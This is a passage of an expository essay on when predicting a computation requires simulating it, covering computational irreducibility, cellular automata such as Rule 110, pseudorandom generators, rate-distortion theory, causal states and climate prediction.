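Multiplying π by 16 moves every digit one place to the left, so multiplying by 16ⁿ⁻¹ puts the nth digit directly after the point. Everything before the point is then irrelevant, and the method avoids computing it:

1. In each term, replace the power of 16 on top by its remainder after division by the number underneath. This changes the term only by a whole number. Repeated squaring finds the remainder without ever writing out the full power.
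2. Add the resulting fractions for all k up to n − 1, discarding whole numbers along the way.
3. Add a few more terms, which quickly become too small to matter.
4. Multiply the fractional part of the total by 16. The whole-number part of the result is the nth digit.

For the eleventh digit, for example, one term is 4 × 16⁹/9. Dividing 16⁹, or 68,719,476,736, by 9 leaves a remainder of 1, so the term contributes 4/9 to the fractional part, and its whole-number part can be ignored.

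Computing the nth base-16 digit of π with the formula takes about n terms. Bailey, Borwein and Plouffe (1997), in *On the rapid computation of various polylogarithmic constants*, report that the running time grows almost in proportion to n and that the method needs virtually no memory. They used it to find the ten billionth digit. The fastest methods for computing all the digits up to the nth also take time only slightly more than proportional to n, so the formula skips the earlier digits without saving much work.

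Because the formula's terms do not depend on one another, many computers can divide the work of calculating them. The PiHex project used almost two thousand computers and a faster version of the formula to find the quadrillionth binary digit of π, which took 1.2 million hours of processor time. People who compute π to a record length can also use the formula to check their last digits without repeating the whole calculation.

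The method works in base 16 because the formula contains powers of 16. Plouffe published a decimal version in 2022, but it effectively requires all the earlier digits.

### Predicting by proof

One can also predict a program's output by reasoning about its code. Suppose a program adds up the first n odd numbers and prints "yes" if the total is a perfect square. After one addition the total is 1, which is 1². If the total is m² after m additions, the next odd number is 2m + 1, so the new total is m² + 2m + 1 = (m + 1)². This step works for every m, so the total is always a square, and one can predict that the program will print "yes" for n = 1,000,000,000,000 without carrying out a trillion additions.

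A proof can also justify replacing one program with another. Trial division tests whether a number is prime by dividing it by every whole number from 2 up to its square root. For a 100-digit prime, this could take 10⁵⁰ divisions. Mathematicians have proved that some much faster tests always give the correct answer, so running one predicts exactly what trial division would output, even though it passes through quite different intermediate states.

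If simulating a program only meant producing the same outputs, every exact predictor would be a simulator, whatever steps it took, and the claim that exact prediction requires simulation would be trivially true.

Sometimes a proof becomes possible only after some simulation. Gosper writes that there is probably no way to tell whether a pattern is a puffer train except by experiment, which means running it until it stops puffing or its debris becomes regular enough for a proof. His example took about 2,000 steps to settle. Once the moving part and its fresh debris repeat exactly, the same sequence must repeat forever because the rules are deterministic. By contrast, when Rokicki ran a pattern called "metacatacryst" for many trillions of generations, he could show only that its growth had been quadratic up to that point.

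Finding a proof may be much harder than computing an answer, so it is usually not worth proving a theorem to predict one short run of a program. But a proof that covers all inputs applies to the next input without further work, whereas a simulation has to start again. No method finds such proofs for every program. Gosper notes that a Life pattern can carry out any computation, so some patterns may never settle down or die out, and their eventual behaviour may stay hidden indefinitely.

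### Lookup tables

A lookup table is the extreme case of skipping steps, because the predictor only has to find the right entry. For the generator above, a table could list the thousandth value after each of the 16 possible starting numbers, so looking up 7 would immediately give 15.

For any deterministic rule with few enough states, a predictor can build a table that gives the state many steps ahead, even if the rule has no useful algebra. It starts with a table of where each state goes in one step. Looking up each entry in that same table gives a two-step table, and repeating this with each new table gives tables for four steps, eight steps and so on. Each doubling takes about N lookups for a system with N states. This is practical for 16 states but not for a row of 100 cells, which has 2¹⁰⁰ states.

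The computer scientist Hector Levesque used this growth in size to argue that a table cannot substitute for knowing how to add. Twenty ten-digit numbers contain 200 digits, so a table of their sums would need about 10²⁰⁰ entries. The observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A book that fits in a room and gives the right sums must therefore contain a method of addition, and someone who memorised it would have learned to add. The usual school method repeatedly applies a table of only 100 single-digit sums and a rule for carrying.

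Levesque's argument shows that a predictor of reasonable size has to exploit some structure in the sums, but it doesn't show that the predictor has to follow the same steps as the system. The predictor could add the twenty numbers in any order, or in groups on separate machines. Some tables also have no structure to exploit. A table that gives one bit for each possible 30-bit input takes about a billion bits, and by the counting argument for typical sequences, most such tables can't be described in far fewer bits.

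On one view, a table that does fit only moves the simulation earlier. Someone had to run the generator, or do equivalent work, to learn that 7 leads to 15, and the table reduces the total amount of computing only if the same entries answer many questions. Building the table for Rule 30 can take longer than the run it is supposed to speed up, which supports this view.

On the other view, whether a predictor simulates depends only on what it does when it answers, regardless of how it was made. A finished table contains no updating states, and its entries would be the same if someone had copied them down while watching the generator run. In that case nobody would have simulated anything, because the generator produced the answers. Many real tables of seasonal averages are compiled from observations in this way.

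The second view is better for deciding what a predictor must contain, and on that view a table predicts without simulating. The first view is better for deciding whether prediction saves work, since the work of filling the table then counts. But a table filled by observation covers only cases that have already occurred, while someone who has the rule can also work out new ones.

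## When must the steps be run?

Nobody has found a shortcut like these for Rule 30. Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to learn its state after n steps is to carry out all n steps. In 1985 he conjectured that most processes are like this.

*Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) compares some of the 256 simplest cellular automata, each started from a single black cell. Simulating n rows can take about n² cell updates, because the rows keep getting longer. But for many rules, a program can write down the nth row directly in about n steps. In Rule 158, for example, row 3 is 1110011 and row 4 is 111011101. Later odd rows add more copies of 0011 to the end of row 3, and later even rows add more copies of 1110 before the final 1 of row 4. Nobody knows a direct method for Rules 30 and 110. If none exists, an exact predictor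 may have to simulate them.

### Why the first wording fails

Under a literal reading of Wolfram's definition, no process is irreducible. For example, a program could run Rule 30 with every cell's colour reversed, using a rule adjusted to match, and switch the colours back only in the final row. It would get the right answer without producing any of the earlier rows, but it would do as much work as simulating Rule 30 directly.

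Under another definition, based on speed alone, a process is irreducible if no program reaches the nth state faster than a simulation does. Zwirn and Delahaye reject this too, because a program can take just as long as a simulation and still follow a different path. The formula for distant digits of π is nearly an example, since it takes almost as long as computing all the digits but never produces the earlier ones. Zwirn (2013) gives the example of factorials in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*. The usual way to compute 10! passes through 8! and 9!, but a program can avoid both by multiplying the same numbers in a different order.

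### A definition based on the path

Zwirn and Delahaye's definition allows small departures from the path of the simulation:

1. Take the fastest program that simulates the process, producing every state in order. If it needs T(n) steps of computing to reach the nth state, it spends T(n)/n on each state on average.
2. Another program follows approximately the same path if it writes down intermediate results r₁, r₂, …, rₙ in order, and a single translating program can turn each rᵢ into the true ith state in much less time than the simulation's average.
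3. The process is irreducible if every program that computes its nth state, for all n, follows approximately the same path.

The program with reversed colours no longer causes trouble, because a translator only has to switch the colours back.

They then prove that no program can compute the nth state of an irreducible process significantly faster than the fastest simulation. By definition, any program that computes the nth state writes down r₁, r₂ and so on along the way. A second program can run the first, pausing it whenever one of these results appears to translate the result into the true state and write that down. This second program is a simulation. The n translations together take much less time than T(n), so the original program can't be significantly faster than the fastest simulation.

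The limit on translation time was too strict. Row n of Rule 30 has 2n + 1 cells, and a simulation spends about n updates per row on average, so a translator that has to write out the row can't be much faster than an average step. Zwirn's 2013 version lets a translation take up to a constant multiple of the average step. The proof still works because the translations then lengthen the computation by at most a constant factor.

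The translator is a map from the predictor's states to the target's, like the maps that define emulation. An exact predictor for an irreducible process therefore contains a step-by-step simulation, but only because the definition requires it. The theorem's limit on speed follows from that requirement, but showing that no faster program exists would not show that every program has to follow the same path.

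According to *Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability* (2026), Markus Müller and his co-author Krumm draw a similar distinction between irreducibility and "computational sourcehood". The latter roughly means that anything that reproduces a process's behaviour must contain a representation of the process that preserves its structure.

The definition covers only programs that work for every n, because for one particular n the fastest program just prints a stored answer. Zwirn distinguishes strongly irreducible functions, which have no shortcut for any n, from irreducible ones, which have none for infinitely many n. For example, suppose f is strongly irreducible and a function g takes the values f(1), 1, f(2), 1, f(3), 1 and so on. Half of g's values are trivial to predict, but the other half are as hard to predict as the values of f.

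### Harmless speed-ups

"No faster" here ignores constant factors, because programmers can always speed up a program by a constant factor. The linear speed-up theorem shows how to make any Turing machine run a hundred times faster, for example, apart from the time it needs to read its input. The new machine packs many symbols into each square of its tape, so one of its steps does the work of many old ones. But if a simulation takes n² steps, making n a hundred times larger makes the run take 10,000 times longer on either machine.

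A program that advances Rule 30 two rows at a time also counts as following the simulation's path under the 2013 definition, because the translator can recover each missing row by applying the rule once to the row before it. *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* describes another modest saving, for Rule 110. Some sequences of cells can't appear after the first few steps, so a program can stop allowing for them.

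The tables that Natal and Al-saadi built for Rule 30 are a borderline case. They reduce the running time by a factor of about log n, which exceeds any constant once n is large enough. But this holds only on a computer that can look up an entry in a huge table in one step. A Turing machine has to move along its tape to reach the entry, so the speedup may not carry over.

### What the time hierarchy theorem proves

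No one has yet proved that any computationally irreducible function exists, according to *Explaining Emergence* (Zwirn, 2023). However, mathematicians have proved that some problems have no large shortcut. The time hierarchy theorem implies that there is a problem that some program solves in about n² log² n steps on inputs of length n, but that no program solves in about n² steps. Similar gaps exist for larger time limits.

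The proof resembles the construction of a sequence that defeats a given predictor. The task is to treat the input as a program, run it on its own text for a limited time, and give the opposite answer. A program that did this within the time limit would contradict itself when given its own text. Slightly more time is enough to do the task without contradiction, because simulating a program takes only about log n times as long as running it directly.

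Zwirn and Delahaye conclude that nobody can speed up a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, by more than a factor of about log² n. Otherwise, one could speed up every program by running it on the faster machine, including programs for problems that the theorem shows can only be solved slowly.

These results limit how fast a program can run, but they don't show that it must pass through any particular states. The problem in the proof is also artificial. Blum's speed-up theorem describes other artificial problems for which every program has a much faster alternative, so there is no fastest simulation to use as a standard. Zwirn assumes that the functions he considers are not of this kind.

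### Rule 110

In the cellular automaton Rule 110, a white cell turns black if its right neighbour is black, and a black cell turns white if both its neighbours are black. *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (Cook, 2009) explains how to encode any Turing machine and its tape as a starting row, so that the automaton runs the machine. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) concludes from this that computing a cell in row N requires simulating every step in sequence.

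Rule 110 can carry out any computation, but that doesn't rule out enormous shortcuts in predicting it. Researchers first assumed that encoding a machine in Rule 110 needed exponential time. If t steps of the machine took 2ᵗ steps of Rule 110, a million steps of Rule 110 would contain only about twenty steps of the machine, and a predictor could run just those twenty.

Turlough Neary and Damien Woods later proved that the encoding needs only polynomial time. Figures in *Small weakly universal Turing machines* (2007) imply that Rule 110 can simulate t steps of a machine in at most about t² log t steps. *Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* (2009) credits them with proving that predicting Rule 110 is P-complete.

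P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, such as n² or n³ steps. Predicting one cell of Rule 110 after t steps is in P, because a simulation needs only about t² updates. With a processor for every cell, the simulation takes about t steps. According to *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete*, a real shortcut on such a parallel computer would take something like log² t steps. That is about 400 steps when t is a million. NC is the class of problems that can be solved this fast with a polynomial number of processors.

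A problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P has a simple conversion into it. Predicting Rule 110 is P-complete, so a highly parallel shortcut for it would provide one for every problem in P. Most computer scientists think this is impossible, but nobody has proved it.

P-completeness also does not rule out smaller shortcuts. For lattice gases, which are simplified models of fluids, *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete* gives a lower limit of roughly the square root of t on the parallel time needed to predict t steps, or about a thousand for a million steps. Even this limit depends on an unproved assumption.

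An automaton that has no fast parallel algorithm can sometimes be predicted faster than by explicit simulation, although *Majority-Vote Cellular Automata, Ising Dynamics, and P-Completeness* treats simulation as the fastest way. *Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* constructs an automaton that imitates a Turing machine slowly, so that it might take a million steps to carry out 100 steps of the machine. Predicting this automaton is P-complete, but anyone who recognises the encoding can run the machine directly for 100 steps.

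Neary and Woods's encoding and the time hierarchy theorem together prove that Rule 110 has no general shortcut as fast as the composed rules for random number generators. Suppose an ordinary computer could find any cell after t steps of Rule 110 in about log² t steps of its own, for every starting row with a short description. It could then encode exponentially long computations in Rule 110 and get their results in polynomial time, which the hierarchy theorem forbids. A general method that takes far fewer than t² steps could still exist.

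It is hard to tell from a rule's appearance whether prediction will be P-complete. *Complexity of Fungal Automaton Prediction* (2026) studies a majority rule in which cells freeze once they change. In one dimension, the prediction problem is in the class NL, which lies inside NC, so a fast parallel method exists. Adapting the same rule to two dimensions makes prediction P-complete.

### Conjectures about particular systems

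Claims that particular natural systems are irreducible are mostly conjecture. Researchers have proved that predicting simplified models of sandpiles, magnets and fluids is P-complete, but these proofs rely on starting arrangements that encode difficult computations, and a real sandpile may never start in one.

Failing to find a shortcut is weak evidence that none exists. Zwirn and Delahaye's list of possible irreducible functions includes 2ⁿ written in decimal. Computing it by doubling n times takes about n² steps, because most of the digits change each time, but repeated squaring with a fast multiplication method takes slightly more than n steps. Their theorem therefore implies that the function is not irreducible.

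Langton's ant, another of Zwirn's candidates, moves around a grid, turning left on white squares and right on black ones, and changing the colour of each square it leaves. Starting on an all-white grid, it wanders apparently at random for about 10,000 steps. It then repeats a 104-step pattern forever, moving away in a straight line. A program can store the early steps and use one division to find the ant's position at any later time. The ant could therefore be irreducible only for other starting grids.

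*Exploring Collatz Dynamics with Human-LLM Collaboration* (2026) makes a more cautious claim about the Collatz process, which halves even numbers and replaces each odd number n with 3n + 1. It suggests that the process may be irreducible, but only as a conjecture, because a problem that no known method can solve isn't necessarily hard for every possible method.

Others object to how people apply the idea to nature. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) argues that unpredictability depends on the level of description, since a simple law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas whose molecules move chaotically. This is a fair objection to calling a whole system unpredictable, but the gas law doesn't give a shortcut to any one molecule's position.

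### Pseudorandom generators

A predictor may also know a system's rule but not its state. For example, anyone who has a pseudorandom generator's program and seed (perhaps 128 bits) can rerun it and get every bit right, but predicting its output from the program and earlier outputs alone is much harder.

The usual standard for such generators is the next-bit test, which goes back to work by Manuel Blum, Silvio Micali and Andrew Yao in the early 1980s. The predictor knows the generator's program but not the seed. It reads the sequence up to some point and guesses the next bit. The generator passes if, for every fast predictor and every position,

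P(correct guess) ≤ 1/2 + ε,

where ε shrinks faster than 1/k, 1/k² or any similar fraction as the seed length k grows. A fast predictor is one whose running time is polynomial in k.

The toy generator x → 5x + 3 (mod 16) fails this test badly. Its outputs alternate between odd and even, so a predictor can always work out the last binary digit of the next output from the current one.

Yao proved that a generator that passes the next-bit test also passes every other fast test of randomness. Suppose some test accepts 1,000 generated bits 10 percentage points more often than 1,000 truly random ones. If the random bits are replaced with generated ones, one position at a time, the acceptance rate rises by 10 points in total, so at least one replacement must raise it by 0.01 points or more. One can then use the test to guess the bit at that position correctly at least 50.01% of the time.

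Generators that pass the test exist if one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute, but no fast program can invert it more than a negligible fraction of the time. Cryptographers generally assume that such functions exist, but nobody has proved it.

A predictor with unlimited time could try all 2¹²⁸ seeds and keep those that reproduce the output so far. After somewhat more than 128 bits of output, usually only the true seed would remain, and the predictor could compute the rest of the sequence. But at a trillion seeds per second, trying them all would take about 10¹⁹ years.

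A generator can be unpredictable from its outputs without being irreducible. Some generators compute their nth block of output by scrambling n together with the seed, so anyone with the seed can compute the billionth block directly, even though no one can predict it from the earlier blocks alone.

A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* notes that one can losslessly "predict" pseudorandom sequences, and that whether this counts as simulation depends on the definition. Rerunning a generator from its seed is a prediction if it gives the bits in advance, and also a step-by-step simulation if it passes through the generator's successive states. Control engineers would call it only a simulation, because it uses no measured outputs. But computing the billionth block directly from the seed predicts that block without simulating the earlier steps.

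### When prediction is harder than generation

Predicting a generator from its outputs can thus be far harder than simulating it from its state. Producing an output that merely looks typical is even easier. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay points out that a simulated coin only has to land heads half the time, whereas a predictor has to say how an actual coin will land.

One of Yudkowsky's examples of text harder to predict than to write is a list that gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes. The writer might multiply 89 by 97 to get 8,633, but a predictor that reads from left to right has to factor 8,633. With primes hundreds of digits long, multiplication is still easy, but no known method can factor the product on an ordinary computer in a practical amount of time.

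In his example of a hash that comes before its text, the predictor likewise has to invert a calculation that the writer did forwards. Suppose the hash has 256 bits and the text is one of 2⁸⁰ equally likely strings. A predictor's loss, in bits, then depends on the order of the page and on how much time the predictor has:

| | Loss on the hash | Loss on the text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Text first, limited time** | 0 | 80 | 80 |
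| **Hash first, unlimited time** | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| **Hash first, limited time** | 256 | 80 | 336 |

A predictor with unlimited time can compute the hashes of all 2⁸⁰ strings in advance, so the order of the hash and the text makes no difference. If its time is limited, the hash looks like 256 random bits, and reading it doesn't help predict the text. One commenter notes that the argument only works if the text has enough entropy. If there were only a million possible strings, the predictor could hash each one and look for a match.

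The example therefore shows that prediction can be harder than generation, but the extra difficulty disappears when the text comes first.

Rule 110 may have a similar asymmetry. Running it forwards is easy, but deciding whether any starting row of a certain kind leads to a given final row may be hard. *Book Review*, a review of Wolfram's *A New Kind of Science*, suggests that this problem may be NP-complete, which would make it as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. A proof would need an efficient way to simulate Turing machines in Rule 110, which Neary and Woods later found.

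Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay replies that a predictor with limited resources would not put much effort into such strings, especially if inverting the process that made them takes a lot of computation. It would accept its uncertainty and work on something else. The commenter adds that people try to predict winning lottery numbers, but the difficulty of this task is little evidence of how clever they are.

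The reply convincingly describes what real predictors will do. But a predictor that remains uncertain isn't predicting exactly, so the reply doesn't show that exact prediction is easier than Yudkowsky claims. In the example, not inverting the hash adds 256 bits to the predictor's loss on one page. If such pages are rare, the predictor may gain more by using the same computing time to improve its predictions of ordinary text.

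## What becomes predictable when only some features matter?

White noise, like the hiss of an untuned radio, is a sequence of independent random values with the same average and variance. Its individual values are unpredictable. If the average is zero, the best guess for every value is zero, and the typical error is as large as the noise itself. We can still predict its spectrum, which shows how much of a signal's power lies at each frequency, because white noise has equal power at all frequencies on average.

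A short recording doesn't show this clearly, because the power measured at one frequency in a single segment of noise typically differs from its long-run average by about 100%. Averaging K independent segments divides this error by √K, so 100 segments reduce it to about 10%. Someone who knows only the variance of the noise, which is one number however long the recording is, can therefore predict the averaged power at any given frequency with a typical error of about 10%.

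### The price of detail

Claude Shannon's rate–distortion theory gives the exact number of bits needed for a given level of detail. A distortion measure quantifies the error of using one outcome in place of another. The rate R(D) is the smallest average number of bits per symbol that can keep the average distortion at or below D.

For independent values from a bell curve with variance σ², with squared error as the distortion,

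R(D) = ½ log₂(σ²/D)

whenever D is at most σ². If D is a quarter of the variance, the formula gives one bit per value, and every extra bit divides the mean squared error by four again. An exact description would take infinitely many bits. An error as large as the variance takes none, because always guessing the average already achieves it.

For fair coin flips, with the share of wrong flips as the distortion,

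R(D) = 1 − H(D)

for D up to one half, where H(D) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability D. Since H(0.11) is about 0.5, tolerating 11% wrong flips halves the number of bits needed.

Leaving out some of the flips saves much less. Recording half of them and guessing the rest gets 25% wrong and uses half a bit per flip. A better method is to divide the flips into groups of three, record which side came up more often in each group, and reproduce all three flips as that side. In six of the eight possible groups, one flip differs from the other two, so this method also gets 25% wrong, but it uses only a third of a bit per flip. The theoretical limit for 25% errors is about 0.19 bits per flip, which codes can approach only by encoding very long groups of flips together.

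We can judge a lossy prediction only after choosing a distortion measure, which specifies the features that matter. The same prediction can be perfect by one measure and poor by another. Suppose a forecaster predicts rain between three and four o'clock, and the predicted amount falls between four and five instead. Her forecast is wrong for both hours but exactly right about the day's total rainfall. Similarly, a description that gets a random 89% of a thousand coin flips right is almost no help in deciding whether the number of heads is odd or even.

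### From describing to predicting

These are the numbers of bits needed to describe something that somebody has already seen. A friend who has watched 1,000 coin flips can send about 500 bits that let a listener get 890 of them right. Before the flips, nobody has those 500 bits, so no predictor can get more than half right on average.

The bits needed for a prediction must come from the predictor's starting information. The mutual information between two variables is how much learning one reduces uncertainty about the other, on average. A predictor can keep its average distortion at or below D only if its starting information and the outcome share at least R(D) bits of mutual information. For example, if today's and tomorrow's temperatures follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.9, they share about 1.2 bits. By Shannon's formula, no forecast of tomorrow's temperature from today's can have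 a mean squared error below 19% of the variance, and a simple linear forecast reaches this limit.

Prediction requires enough shared information, but the predictor also needs time to extract it, as the example of the hash printed before its text shows. The predictor needs a program and memory as well.

### When a feature can be forecast by itself

Some features can be predicted from their present values alone. If f is the target's update rule, a feature h has this property exactly when h(f(x)) depends only on h(x), which is also the condition that makes h a homomorphism. On the twelve-position dial, whether the position is odd or even meets this condition, but whether it is in the lower or upper half does not.

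Systems that change at random have a similar condition, known as lumpability. A predictor may merge states into groups if all the states within a group have the same total chance of moving into each of the groups. Consider a toy model of the weather in which tomorrow's chances depend only on today:

| Today | Dry tomorrow | Drizzle tomorrow | Downpour tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dry** | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
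| **Drizzle** | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| **Downpour** | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Drizzle and downpours are both followed by a dry day 40% of the time, so someone who only wants to know whether it will be wet or dry can merge them. In the resulting two-state model, a dry day is followed by a wet day with probability 0.3, and a wet day is followed by a dry day with probability 0.4. This model forecasts wet and dry days as well as the full model does.

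If the last row becomes 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, downpours tend to persist. The chance of a dry day tomorrow then depends on the kind of rain today, and the merged model no longer works. If yesterday was dry and today is wet, the chance of a dry day tomorrow is 30%. After a second wet day it drops to about 23%, because that day's rain is more likely to be a downpour. Wet and dry days are still partly predictable, but the predictor must track either the kind of rain or the length of the wet spell.

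### Coarse versions of cellular automata

The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for features of this kind in the 256 simplest cellular automata. They wanted to know whether an automaton that is computationally irreducible in every detail could still be predictable at a coarser level. Their method has three steps:

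1. Divide the row into blocks of N cells. Run the rule for N steps on every possible stretch of 3N cells, to find how each block's contents depend on the earlier contents of the block and its two neighbours.
2. Choose a way of merging the 2ᴺ possible blocks into fewer kinds.
3. Check whether the kind of a block after N steps depends only on the earlier kinds of the block and its neighbours. If it does, the kinds form a cellular automaton of their own, with larger cells and longer time steps.

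The coarse automaton has to match the original exactly from every starting row, and most ways of merging blocks fail this test. Blocks of four cells can be merged into two kinds in 65,534 ways, and blocks of five in more than four billion. Israeli and Goldenfeld tried every merger into two kinds for blocks of up to four cells. They also searched for mergers into more than two kinds, by merging two blocks and then making whatever further mergers were needed for an exact match.

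They found coarse versions of 240 of the 256 rules. The exceptions were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, along with their mirror images and colour reversals. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, used a faster search to cover every merger of blocks of up to seven cells that turns one of the 256 rules into another. They found 56 new pairs of rules, but no coarse version of the remaining 16. Nobody knows whether those rules have coarse versions with larger blocks, because there is no general method for proving that a coarse version does not exist.

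Predicting a coarse version of the cellular automaton Rule 146 can take much less work than predicting every cell. Under Rule 146, a cell is black at the next step if it and both its neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. The resulting patterns look random. But if we mark only the blocks of three cells that are entirely black, the marked blocks follow Rule 128, under which a cell stays black only if both its neighbours are black.

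Three black cells in a row can come only from five black cells in a row, which can come only from seven, and so on. A three-cell block is therefore entirely black after 3,000 steps only if it started in the middle of 6,003 black cells in a row. A predictor can check those cells instead of carrying out about nine million cell updates. However, a random starting row almost never contains such a long black stretch, so the prediction will nearly always be that the block is not entirely black.

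Rule 184, a simple model of traffic in which a car moves one square to the right whenever that square is empty, has a more informative coarse version. *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* shows that the number of cars in each pair of squares follows its own rule. This coarse version distinguishes traffic jams, flowing traffic and empty road, but doesn't show which square of a pair a lone car occupies.

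Nobody has shown that the rules in these two examples are irreducible, so neither example proves that an irreducible system can have predictable features. Israeli and Goldenfeld accept only one of the 256 rules as proven irreducible: Rule 110, which can carry out any computation. Under Zwirn's stricter definition, even Rule 110 has not been proven irreducible.

The predictable coarse version of Rule 110 is trivial. It marks only blocks with the pattern 01010, which can appear in the starting row but never afterwards, so every mark disappears at the first coarse step and none returns. *Prediction* (2010) cites this work as showing that Rule 110 becomes "relatively simple and predictable" from a coarse-grained perspective. That is misleading, because knowing that one pattern is absent doesn't help predict the result of a computation the automaton carries out.

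Other coarse versions of Rule 110 keep much more detail, but they are no simpler to predict. One uses blocks of 12 cells and merges only block states whose differences have no effect on what happens next, so it retains all of the original's long-term behaviour. This merging removes 1,131 of the 4,096 possible block states, or about 28%.

Coarse-graining Rule 146 into Rule 128 discards differences that affect what happens next. It treats seven of the eight possible blocks as the same, and swapping one of these seven for another can change an ever-growing part of the row. But the swap never affects which blocks are entirely black. Coarse-graining can turn a complex automaton into a simple one only by discarding differences of this sort.

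Less trivial examples exist outside the 256 rules. Albert and Culik designed a 14-colour automaton that can imitate any other cellular automaton, and left part of its rule unspecified. With a suitable choice for that part, the automaton has a four-colour coarse version in which every cell keeps its colour forever. This version tracks three kinds of lasting structure and ignores the complicated activity around them. Israeli and Goldenfeld also describe an automaton whose cells each contain a letter, which follows Rule 110, and a digit, which follows Rule 128. The digits are easy to predict whatever the letters do, although this is because the two halves never interact.

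### Causal states

Israeli and Goldenfeld merged the states of systems whose rules they knew. A predictor with only a record of a system's past outputs can merge pasts instead. James Crutchfield and his colleagues treat two pasts as equivalent if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. *Taxonomy of Prediction* (Jurgens and Crutchfield, 2025) calls each class of equivalent pasts a causal state.

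Suppose a source repeatedly flips a fair coin and writes 0 for tails and 11 for heads, so its 1s always come in runs of even length. If an even number of 1s has appeared since the last 0, the next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If an odd number has appeared, the next bit must be 1. The infinitely many possible pasts therefore fall into two causal states.

A predictor can track the causal state with a single switch, which it flips at every 1 and resets at every 0. Storing a fixed number of recent bits does not always work, because a long run of 1s can fill the record. A predictor that starts in the middle of such a run can't tell which state the source is in until the first 0 arrives. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) describes the temporary states a predictor passes through before then as the effort of synchronising with the process.

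The entropy of the causal states measures how much memory the predictor uses on average. The source spends two thirds of its time in the even state and one third in the odd state, so the entropy is about 0.92 bits. With this memory, the predictor's average loss is 0.67 bits per symbol. A third of the symbols are 0s, so a predictor that remembers only the last symbol also uses 0.92 bits of memory, but its average loss is 0.87 bits per symbol.

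In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that no predictor working from the past can do better than one that uses causal states, and that none can do equally well with less memory. A predictor's memory can't contain more information about the future than the whole past does, and causal states preserve all of that information because they merge only pasts that give the same forecast. A predictor that merged pasts from different causal states would have to make the same forecast for both, which would be wrong for at least one.

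Every optimal predictor must therefore distinguish all the causal states, except in cases with probability zero. It may make further distinctions that don't improve its forecasts. *What Is a Macrostate?* describes the causal states as the coarsest division of pasts that still allows optimal prediction.

The causal states reveal little about the mechanism that produces the outputs. The source above would have the same two states if it used a decaying atom instead of a coin. A sequence of fair coin flips has only one causal state because past flips don't change the forecast, even though each coin's motion through the air may be very complicated. An optimal predictor must match the structure of the output's probabilities, but it doesn't have to model the mechanism accurately.

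### Trading accuracy for memory

Optimal prediction can require a great deal of memory even when the past holds very little information about the future. Jurgens and Crutchfield describe processes like this, which look almost random but contain faint correlations over very long stretches. In some processes, the memory needed is infinite even though the past and future share a finite amount of information.

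A lossy version of causal states merges pasts with similar futures as well as those with identical ones. One way to choose the mergers is to minimise

memory + β × loss,

where both are in bits and β sets the price of inaccuracy. When β is very large, the result is the ordinary causal states. When β is zero, it is best to remember nothing.

The toy weather model with persistent downpours has three causal states, one for each kind of day. In the long run, 40% of days are dry, 20% have drizzle and 40% have downpours. A predictor that gives probabilities for tomorrow's weather has these options:

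| What it remembers about today | Memory (bits) | Average loss per day (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| **Dry, drizzle or downpour** | 1.52 | 1.14 |
| **Downpour or not** | 0.97 | 1.17 |
| **Wet or dry** | 0.97 | 1.29 |
| **Nothing** | 0 | 1.52 |

Merging drizzle with dry days saves more than a third of the memory and adds only about 0.04 bits to the daily loss. Merging drizzle with downpours adds about four times as much, even though both are rain. Under this trade-off between memory and loss, remembering all three kinds of day is worthwhile only if β is more than about 15.

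The best merger would change if the forecaster cared about a different feature, such as whether the day after tomorrow will be dry. Full causal states keep all the information about the future, which is enough for optimal prediction under any reasonable loss function, according to *An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series*. A lossy predictor gives up that generality to save memory.

### Weather and climate

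Even when the exact state of a chaotic system can't be forecast, its long-run averages can remain predictable. A simple example is the rule

x → 4x(1 − x),

which keeps x between 0 and 1. Errors double at each step on average, so forecasts of x itself soon fail. Yet for almost every starting value, x spends exactly one third of its time below ¼ in the long run. A formula gives the share of time that x spends below any value c, as (2/π) arcsin √c, so nobody has to follow the sequence to find it.

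The atmosphere behaves similarly. Suppose forecast errors double every two days, and the error in today's measurements is 1% of the typical difference between two randomly chosen days. The forecast then becomes worthless after about 13 days, and halving the measurement error adds only two more. Real errors grow at different rates on different scales, but forecasts of a particular day's weather still lose almost all their value within a few weeks, whether forecasters use physical equations or neural networks trained on past weather.

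Climate is the statistics of weather, and those statistics can be predicted much further ahead than the weather itself. If a town's average July temperature varies by about 1.5 °C from year to year, an average over 30 Julys will typically be within about 0.3 °C of the long-run mean. This follows from the same square-root rule that makes the spectrum of white noise predictable.

However, past averages predict future ones well only while the conditions that produced them stay the same. As greenhouse gases warm the planet, a table of old July temperatures becomes misleading. Climate scientists run step-by-step simulations of the atmosphere and oceans, often many times from slightly different starting states, and average the results. The simulated storms don't occur on the same dates as real ones, but the averages can still be accurate. Predicting only statistics avoids the need for an exact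 starting state, but simulation may still be the best available way to predict those statistics.

### Do more revealing predictions need more faithful models?

The twelve-position dial, which moves forward five positions at each tick, offers a simple test of the LessWrong commenter's claim that more revealing predictions require more of an isomorphism to a simulation. Suppose a predictor knows the starting position and has to predict a feature at every future tick. Some starting positions give the same answers forever, so the predictor can treat them as one group. The number of groups it must distinguish depends on the feature:

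| Feature | Possible answers at each tick | Groups of starting positions |
|---|---|---|
| **Odd or even** | 2 | 2 |
| **Remainder after division by 3** | 3 | 3 |
| **Both of these** | 6 | 6 |
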